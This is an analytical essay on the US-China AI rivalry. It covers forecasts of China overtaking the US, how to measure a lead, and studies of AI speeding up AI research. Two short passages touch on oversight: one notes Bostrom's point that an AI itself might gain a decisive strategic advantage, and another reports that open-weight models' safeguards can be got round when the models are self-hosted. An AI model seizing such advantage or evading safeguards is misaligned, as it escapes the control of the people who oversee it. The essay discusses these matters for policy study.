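# Can the United States keep its lead in AI over rival states?

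## The rivalry, the terms and the main events

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. American officials generally describe their country as ahead and want to keep it there. Since 2017, China's government has aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is hard to establish how large the American lead is, partly because people use "lead" to mean several different things.

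### Who competes

Private companies do most AI development. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. The Chinese field is more crowded. Reuters, in *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, named five firms that had finished or were developing very large models: the specialist AI developers Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and the food delivery company Meituan. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and both it and the internet company Tencent back Moonshot.

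The two governments shape what their companies can do. Washington limits the chips that Chinese firms can buy and tries to speed up data-centre construction at home. Beijing sets multi-year targets, keeps American models out of its market and presses whole industries to adopt AI. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) says Washington is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting that cheap, widely used models will matter more. This contrast is a little too neat, since Chinese companies are also trying to build the most capable models, but it helps to explain how officials in both capitals can think their position will improve with time.

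Russia and most other states matter less at the frontier of AI because they have too little data-centre capacity. JPMorganChase puts installed capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States, 31.9 in China, 11.9 in the whole European Union and 1.2 in Russia. The United States and China together hold about seven-tenths of the world total. A country with few data centres can still use other people's models for military purposes, but it will struggle to train a leading one. Some smaller players matter as suppliers. Taiwan leads in manufacturing advanced chips, and the Netherlands leads in making the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

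### The basic terms

A model is the main program in an AI system. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's answers are good. Companies guard the weights because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and few models keep that status for long.

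OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights on servers they control. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. Publication is hard to undo, and it weakens any safeguards the developer built in. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, warned in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

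Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. Running a model for millions of users can take more compute over its lifetime than training it did. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same total.

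Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights. DeepSeek (2025) distilled its own R1 model into six smaller ones, reported that two of them matched OpenAI's o1-mini, and released R1 under a licence that allowed others to distill it too. The international dispute is over distillation without permission. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of sending large numbers of queries to their models to collect the models' reasoning, and Beijing calls the accusation baseless.

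Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology to foreign buyers. In this rivalry they apply mainly to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A seller must apply for a licence, which the government can refuse.

Adoption is the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy or an army. A model can score highest on every test and still change little if few people use it.

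### Four ways to lead

"Leading in AI" can mean having the best model, the most compute, the widest use or the strongest AI-equipped military. A country can lead in one of these ways without leading in the others.

Test scores are the usual evidence for which model is best. In July 2026 the United States led narrowly on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 57, according to The Decoder's article *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

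The American advantage in compute is wider. The United States has almost 1.7 times China's data-centre capacity, according to the figures above. These figures probably understate the gap in capacity for AI, because they count data centres of every sort, while American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese ones. JPMorganChase also cites estimates, from a news report of March 2025, that as many as 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle.

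The United States has the highest-scoring AI models but ranked only 21st in the world for adoption in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3 per cent of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent. Both figures are from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

Some countries are ahead of the United States in AI adoption, but whether China is one of them depends on whether one counts people or machines. An earlier set of Microsoft figures, in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put the United States at 26.3 per cent and China at 15.4 per cent. Microsoft bases these estimates partly on data from Windows computers and adjusts for devices the data does not cover. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage of parts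 of China is thin, so the Chinese figure is rough. The figures also count people who have used a chatbot or similar tool, so they are a poor guide to adoption in factories. China has a clear lead there, with more than two million industrial robots installed, according to Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026).

Military strength is the hardest of the four to compare, because armed forces do not publish test results for their AI systems. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the uses that worry American officials, including faster and more accurate military decisions, better planning and logistics, autonomous military systems and the production of weapons of mass destruction. Almost none of these follow automatically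 from having the best chatbot. An army that has spent years fitting a middling model into its logistics may get more from AI than an army whose country has a better model but whose officers seldom use it.

### Ahead, supreme or level

From here on, an AI lead means the time, usually measured in months, between one country reaching a level of AI capability and another matching it. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024 and released the full version that December. DeepSeek announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and said it performed on a par with o1. If DeepSeek was right, the lead was about four months counted from the preview and under two counted from the full release. Neither count includes any unreleased models OpenAI had by January.

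Being ahead means having such a lead, of any length. Supremacy is a lead so large that no rival can contest it. Parity is a gap too small to change what either side can do. A decisive advantage is one large enough for its holder to impose its will before rivals can respond.

Politicians and reporters often don't distinguish a lead in AI from supremacy. "AI supremacy" is now a common name for whatever the United States and China are competing over, even when the gap under discussion is a matter of months. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even if he was right, that lead falls well short of supremacy, because a rival eighteen months behind can still compete.

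Brookings, a Washington research institute, published the opposite view three months earlier, arguing that two countries only months apart are effectively tied. That is too sweeping, because the same few months can matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another. An insurance company that gets a better document summariser in June instead of January has lost little, but in cyber security a similar delay can be serious. JPMorganChase points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found software weaknesses which human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. A country that has such a tool half a year early can repair its own systems, or break into someone else's, before the other side knows where the weaknesses are.

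Kimi K3's test results are also too uneven to sum up in a single word such as "parity". The model came within three points of the best American score on a general index. In cyber tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, it did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well behind the leading American models.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade. This did not mean that the United States was a decade ahead, because the time China would need to overtake it depends on how fast each side is moving as well as on the distance between them.

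A country that is only one year ahead can still be ten years from losing its lead, if the follower gains 1.2 months on it every year. If the leader were ten years ahead, the follower could catch up within a decade only by moving at twice the leader's speed, covering twenty years' worth of progress in ten. In general, a lead of *g* years lasts *g*/*d* years when the follower gains *d* years on the leader each year. If *d* is zero, even a three-month lead lasts indefinitely.

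The Brookings argument holds up best on how quickly China has been catching up. Brookings notes that in 2017 nobody was measuring the American lead over China in months, and DW describes the gap shrinking from up to five years to a few months. Brookings also projects that, if both countries continue at their present rates, by 2036 the United States will be the one eager to prove itself China's technological peer. This projection is weaker, because a follower can learn from work the leader has already done but loses that help once it draws level. The pace of catching up is therefore a doubtful guide to what happens afterwards.

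### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- 20 July 2017. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set three targets, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017): to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by the first date and 1 trillion by the last. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips.

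- 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The rules covered the chips themselves, the equipment for making them and the help that Americans could give to certain Chinese chip factories. Earlier measures had mostly singled out particular companies.

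- 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, under a licence that let anyone use it commercially. Many Americans had assumed a much wider gap, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

- 17 July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters the largest open-weight model up to that time. On its Kimi website the company conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Washington took it seriously all the same. DW reported within a week that Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

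- 23 to 26 September 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington, four months after Trump's trip to Beijing. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Some American advocates of AI safety had hoped for closer scrutiny of models or a slower pace, and others wanted Trump to confront Xi over distillation. Trump said instead that both leaders were content to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn't—achieved* (2026).

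The United States and China are still competing while they talk. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days later and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent called the agreement a major achievement of the trip. He also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

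## The warning that America could lose its lead within ten years

The best-known version of the ten-year warning comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which studied what AI meant for American defence. Its 15 members came from technology companies, government and universities. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Their final report, published on 1 March 2021, contains two forecasts, each with its own condition. People tend to quote only one of the forecasts and leave out its condition.

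### What the commission forecast

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader "in the next decade if current trends do not change". It also said that the American armed forces' "competitive military-technical advantage could be lost within the next decade" unless they adopted AI faster across their missions. Both periods end around March 2031.

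Either the leadership forecast or the military forecast could come true without the other. Only the leadership forecast names a rival, China. It depends on "current trends", which could mean almost anything, while the military forecast depends on something the Pentagon largely controls.

The commission attached no probability to either forecast and chose no measure of leadership. Its wording also varied. NSCAI's strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI, but went no further than taking its ambition seriously. Together, these statements describe a real possibility that Americans should plan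 for, a much weaker claim than Axios' headline on the day, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*.

The forecast that the United States could lose its lead within ten years was not especially bold. Schmidt said in 2020, according to *China Threatens U.S*, that the United States was "a year or two ahead of China". China would erase a lead of that size within ten years even if it caught up slowly.

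### Earlier and rival versions

The ten-year horizon predates the commission. China's government had set 2030 as its own target in July 2017, and Americans were soon repeating the timetable, not always accurately. That November, in Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), Schmidt summarised the plan as China catching up by 2020, being "better than us" by 2025 and dominating the industries of AI by 2030, although the plan's 2025 target covered only some technologies and applications. The headline presented his summary as a prediction, but he himself predicted that the American lead would last about five more years, after which China would "catch up extremely quickly". In December, CNAS's think-tank commentary *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) stated that China had announced it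 would lead the world in AI by 2025.

In December 2019 Schmidt and Work wrote, in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that the United States was in danger of losing its global leadership in AI "in the next decade". They called this an initial assessment because the commission was still at work. The same month Tortoise Intelligence, a research company, published an index that scored 54 countries on seven indicators, including talent, research and commercial ventures. It showed the United States as the undisputed leader and China on course to pass it in five to ten years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*. In 2020 Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China was on a path to overtake the United States in applying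 AI in the decade ahead.

Nicolas Chaillan made the strongest claim, telling the Financial Times in October 2021 that the contest with China was "already a done deal". He had just resigned as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force. A subheading in Reuters' *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* credits him with forecasting Chinese dominance within a decade, but the story attributes that forecast to Western intelligence assessments. Two months later, the Belfer Center's *Great Tech Rivalry* (2021) said China already led in some technologies and was likely to overtake the United States in others within ten years.

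| Who and when | Date given | What would count as losing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's State Council, July 2017 | 2030 (a target) | China becomes the world's main centre of AI innovation | DigiChina |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | Lead lasts to about 2022 | China catches up; no measure given | Defense One |
| Schmidt and Work, December 2019 | About 2029 | Loss of global leadership in AI and of the "innovation edge" | Lifeboat Foundation |
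| Tortoise Intelligence, December 2019 | 2024 to 2029, at current growth | China passes the United States on an index | South China Morning Post |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | About 2030 | China overtakes in applying AI | Belfer Center |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | About 2031, if trends do not change | China becomes the world's AI leader | NSCAI |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | About 2031, if adoption does not speed up | The armed forces lose their technical advantage | NSCAI |
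| Western intelligence assessments, October 2021 | About 2031 | China dominates AI, synthetic biology and genetics | Reuters |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | Already lost; no chance "in 15 to 20 years" | China controls everything from media narratives to geopolitics | Reuters |
| Belfer Center, December 2021 | About 2031 | China overtakes in particular technologies | Belfer Center |

Schmidt was involved in half of the ten rows, so the consensus is narrower than it looks. The forecasters also relied on one another, as the footnotes to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) show. The draft cites the Tortoise index for the claim that China could become the leading AI power within a decade. It cites an essay by Allison and Schmidt, the commission's own chair, for the claim that China was already a peer in some areas.

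The forecasters also disagreed about what losing would involve. CFR's reply to Chaillan, *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible*, opens by asking what being first in AI applications means and whether it matters. The grimmest answer came in 2022 from Schmidt's next organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which imagined China cutting off supplies of rare earths and advanced chips, a depression in the United States and an American retreat over Taiwan.

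In November 2024 another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a different goal. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. But Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and were not aiming for AGI. If so, the United States could build AGI first and China could still meet its own goals for 2030.

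### The evidence and what it missed

Allison and Schmidt made the fullest public case that China was about to overtake the United States, and they relied mostly on numerical comparisons. China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, and it was producing 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, while American start-ups received 40 per cent. Allison and Schmidt also cited a projection that by 2025 China would lead in the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers. They added that 900 million people in China used Tencent's WeChat Pay, while 22 million Americans used Apple Pay.

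Allison and Schmidt admitted that patents vary in quality and that China still trailed in breakthrough papers. A bigger problem was that their counts measured the AI of the 2010s, when the successful products recognised faces, transcribed speech or scored borrowers. Companies making such products benefit from a huge population whose data they can collect. Allison and Schmidt called China the Saudi Arabia of data, and quoted an investor's estimate that its facial recognition firms had a million times more images than their American counterparts. But images of faces are little help in training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn mainly from text and code that developers in either country can gather.

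They also wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI. That claim looks much weaker now that American developers have spent so much on chips and data centres, but it wasn't foolish. Chinese developers with worse chips have stayed close to the American ones, and skilled engineers must be part of the reason.

The commission had better warning of what was coming. In NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and remarked that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that wrote almost like humans. But they didn't develop the point much. They ranked talent as the most essential ingredient of AI and expected the next decade of research to concentrate on building in existing knowledge and making systems more robust. Their example of what better language software might do was real-time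 translation of obscure languages. In their letter, Schmidt and Work came closer to anticipating what happened. They described soaring demand for computing power and worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs.

Allison and Schmidt argued in 2020 that China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about putting existing AI to use, and that the United States would have it if the decade brought breakthroughs. Their argument has held up better than the statistics around it. The decade has brought both, with American companies building the first powerful language models and China putting far more robots into its factories.

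### If current trends do not change

The commission's forecasts that the United States could lose its lead within ten years assumed that existing trends would continue, so the fact that China has not overtaken the United States doesn't by itself refute them. If the trends continued and the United States still kept its lead, the warning was wrong, or at least too strong. If the trends changed, nobody can be sure whether the change protected the lead or the lead was never in danger.

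The commission never listed the trends it meant, but its recommendations show what it wanted to change.

It wanted the government to double spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $1 billion in 2021. In 2024 a group of senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was still proposing $32 billion, according to *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary on their plan. Congress appears never to have appropriated anything close to that amount.

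Washington did much more about chips. The commission wanted the United States to have several domestic sources of advanced chips and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Each generation is one step in shrinking the circuits. Schmidt and Work suggested federal incentives of perhaps $35 billion, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing. The commission had also asked for export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, and the Commerce Department announced broad controls in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, among the officials behind them.

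How much the controls achieved is disputed, but China is still behind in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares AI supply chains and rates the "G7+", the Group of Seven rich democracies and their partners, as dominant in semiconductors. This is not quite what the commission asked for, because much of that strength belongs to Taiwan. Schmidt and Work had complained that most of the best chips came from a single plant 110 miles from the Chinese mainland.

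The commission set a 2025 deadline for military AI readiness. It left the Pentagon to choose the performance goals that would define readiness, so there is no agreed test of whether the armed forces met the deadline. Spending is a rough indicator. According to Transformer, the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, but the department's budget request for AI a little more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

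Some trends therefore changed as the commission wished, and others barely moved. The biggest change came from private investment, which the commission had discounted. Schmidt (2020), in *Silicon Valley Needs the Federal Government*, argued that Americans had relied too much on the private sector to keep their lead. The NSCAI draft stated more bluntly that even large technology firms could not be expected to compete with China's resources or make the investments the United States would need. American companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised about $2 billion in several private rounds and a stock market listing.

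Strictly speaking, the leadership forecast remains untested, because its condition no longer holds. It is hard to give the commission much credit for that, since companies would very probably have invested heavily in AI after ChatGPT's success even if nobody in Washington had warned them about China. The commission deserves more credit for the chip policies, which commissioners asked for and one commissioner helped to bring about.

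### The critics and the commissioners' interests

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) welcomed the report as the start of a much-needed national strategy for technology. In *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2021) objected that the commission had assumed, without examination, that national security comes from military advantage and that military advantage comes from dominance in AI. She disputed the consequences of losing the lead more than the forecast itself. In her view, Americans would not necessarily be less safe if China overtook the United States within ten years.

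The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the warning to the weapons "gaps" of the Cold War. The comparison is a criticism, because the most famous of them, the missile gap of about 1960, turned out to be in America's favour. It fits AI less well because Americans can download and test many of China's best models, whereas they could not enter Soviet bases to count missiles. The article also argued that the commission wanted to beat China by harnessing private companies for military purposes, which would make the United States more like its rival. The commissioners had tried to pre-empt this objection by writing that they were not calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

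Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, whose companies all sell cloud computing. The commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Schmidt and Work foresaw hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending. Chaillan had a commercial interest too. When he declared the contest lost, he was listed as founder and technology chief of a cyber security start-up that sold to federal agencies, Verdict reported.

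Schmidt and Work presented the executives' experience as a strength, writing that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. In VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Schmidt also said that the recommendations distilled the views of hundreds of experts. In its account of its work, the NSCAI mentions hundreds of discussions with ethicists, academics, soldiers, diplomats and others.

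That reply is good on some subjects and poor on others. Someone who has moved a large company onto AI can give an army useful advice on doing the same. That experience is much less help in predicting China's progress over ten years, for which the commission relied on an outside index and an essay by its chair. The number of people consulted also doesn't show how many agreed. A commercial interest is a reason to check the commission's claims, but some are easy to confirm, such as the claim that the United States depended on Taiwan for advanced chips. Some of its proposals would also have given universities and small firms more of the computing power that the big companies already had.

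### Past the halfway mark

By December 2026, a little over half of the commission's decade has passed. China has not overtaken the United States on test scores, where the best American models still lead by a matter of months, but it has come closer, as the commission expected. Schmidt's 2017 forecast was right about how fast China would catch up but set the date too early. His five years ended in 2022, and DeepSeek's R1 did not appear until January 2025. Chaillan's claim that the race was a "done deal" looks wrong.

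If AI leadership means more than having the best model, the picture is mixed. Goujon and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into eight layers and compare China with the G7+ in each. They put the G7+ ahead in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. They put China ahead in critical raw materials, energy and connected devices, and judge the two sides to be equal in AI models. This comparison overstates the United States' own position because it includes capabilities that belong to its allies.

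The leadership forecast could still come true by 2031, though taking the lead is harder than catching up. The military forecast may already have come true, or may be far from doing so, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

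## Why an AI lead might decide questions of security

Suchman's objection to the 2021 commission, that losing the AI lead would not necessarily make Americans less safe, needs an answer. The usual one has four premises:

1. AI improves most of the tasks that matter for security, from spying and hacking to military planning and weapons design.
2. Leads compound, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. The leader can turn its lead into power before the rival catches up.
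4. The rival cannot cancel that power by other means, such as nuclear weapons.

A lead becomes a decisive advantage only if all four conditions are met. If AI merely improves how well the tasks are done, a lead is still worth having, as better aircraft or codebreakers are, but a rival can tolerate being behind.

### Who argues what

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world, which is much more than a state would need to beat one rival in one dispute.

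Bostrom argued that whether one project came to dominate would depend on how quickly AI improved. He observed that the leading projects in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years apart. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within days, a project a few months ahead would finish before its nearest competitor had begun. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably go through it together and none would dominate. He was writing about projects, which might belong to companies or governments, and he also considered that the AI itself might gain the advantage.

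Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, after which a lead of only months could decide a war. He compared such a war to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army whose technology was perhaps twenty or thirty years older. Aschenbrenner accepts all four premises, including the one about nuclear weapons.

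Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more guarded. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models to themselves for a time, and that because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises his more recent position, which is that AI should advance at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead of the models' abilities, and that this is compatible with staying competitive with China. This position assumes that the United States has some time to spare.

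The 2021 commission made the least speculative argument. It argued mostly that AI helps militaries do their tasks better, and it warned that defending against AI-equipped enemies without using AI was "an invitation to disaster". This doesn't depend on AI accelerating its own development, so the commission could be right even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about everything else. But its argument doesn't show that an AI lead would give a decisive advantage.

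### Which tasks AI improves

The evidence is strongest for work that people do on computers, especially hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber security risk, and it limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and stood to gain from the warning, but OpenAI's decision to restrict its product shortly before a stock market listing is harder to explain as salesmanship.

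Chinese specialists describe the same change. Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says in the state-run Global Times article *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* that finding software flaws has become "a fairly ordinary skill" for anyone with a frontier model. According to the article, severe flaws used to appear once or twice a year and now come in clusters.

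Intelligence agencies have found more mundane uses. By July 2025 every American intelligence agency was using the leading labs' models, and much of the early work used chatbots to go through top-secret data, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The official who led OpenAI's work with these agencies conceded that adoption was slower than it should be.

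There is less evidence about combat itself. AI can help to plan a campaign or steer a drone, but it can't replace ammunition, ships or fuel, and it doesn't determine whether a government is willing to take casualties. The phrase "most tasks that matter for security" is therefore too broad for now, and "most tasks that people do at a keyboard" would be more accurate.

### The arithmetic of a lead

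A lead of a given length matters more when the technology is improving faster. Suppose some capability doubles every *d* months in both countries, and the follower is *T* months behind. The leader has doubled its capability *T*/*d* times since it was where the follower is now, so its capability is 2^(*T*/*d*) times the follower's.

The current American lead is plausibly seven months. That would make the United States about five times as capable as its rivals if AI capability doubles every three months, but only one and a half times as capable if it doubles every twelve.

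| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If both countries keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio stays at 5 or 1.5, and the lead in months doesn't change either. Arithmetic like this therefore doesn't show that leads grow by themselves, though people often use it to argue that they do. For a lead to compound, the leader has to speed up in a way that the follower cannot copy.

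In a hypothetical case, AI capability doubles every twelve months in both countries, and the United States is seven months ahead, so American capability is about 1.5 times Chinese capability. American models then become good enough at research to cut the American doubling time to three months. China, still doubling every twelve months, takes seven months to reach the same threshold, and by then the ratio has risen to about 5. If Chinese models then speed up Chinese research just as much, the ratio stays at 5 and the lead is still seven months.

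If China, with fewer chips for experiments, gets its doubling time down only to six months, then a year after it reaches the threshold, the United States is 20 times as capable as China and its lead has grown from seven months to thirteen. The lead compounds in this case, at least as much because of the difference in chips as because of the original seven months.

These ratios also apply only to the quantity that is doubling, so being five times as efficient at AI research doesn't make a country's army five times as strong.

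### TasteVal and the fast case

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a doubling time of three months or less, at least as fast as the one in the table, for the ability to run AI experiments. They wrote eight new problems of the kind that AI developers work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposes an experiment but writes no code for it. A second model carries out the experiment on a single H100 chip, and the first model then studies the results and decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

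Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and gave them the same equipment and limits as the models. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure is chip time, so a model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

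Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 5 months. Over that range, a seven-month lead makes the leader between 2.6 and 17 times as efficient.

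When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time in the same experiments and compared only the final results, they found slower growth. Performance had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead would have 1.4 times the follower's performance. A follower might therefore use several times as much chip time and still get results not far behind the leader's.

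Choosing which problems to work on may be the most valuable part of research, but TasteVal doesn't measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this skill. The study had models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time, and random guessing would give 50 per cent.

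The TasteVal problems are also small and well defined. Each needs one chip and can usually be scored in under ten minutes, while the leading labs run huge experiments on many chips at once. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 official solutions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human solutions did either.

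The three-month trend includes only models that were at the frontier when they came out, so it shows how fast the leaders are improving but gives little information about the followers. That is its biggest gap for judging national leads. The leader's advantage also shrinks if it sells the model that speeds up its research, because the follower can then use that model too.

When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their result into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance of runaway progress driven by research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it's wise to treat it as one. Still, AI now clearly speeds up AI research, though nobody has shown that the benefit goes mainly to whoever is ahead.

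### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much greater lead in a much more destructive technology, the atomic bomb. It tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union had none until it tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949.

The United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly on atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He got around the blockade by flying in food and coal.

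The United States at first had few atomic bombs to threaten anyone with. Declassified government figures give a stockpile of 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers, chaired by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but concluded that it would not by itself force a surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

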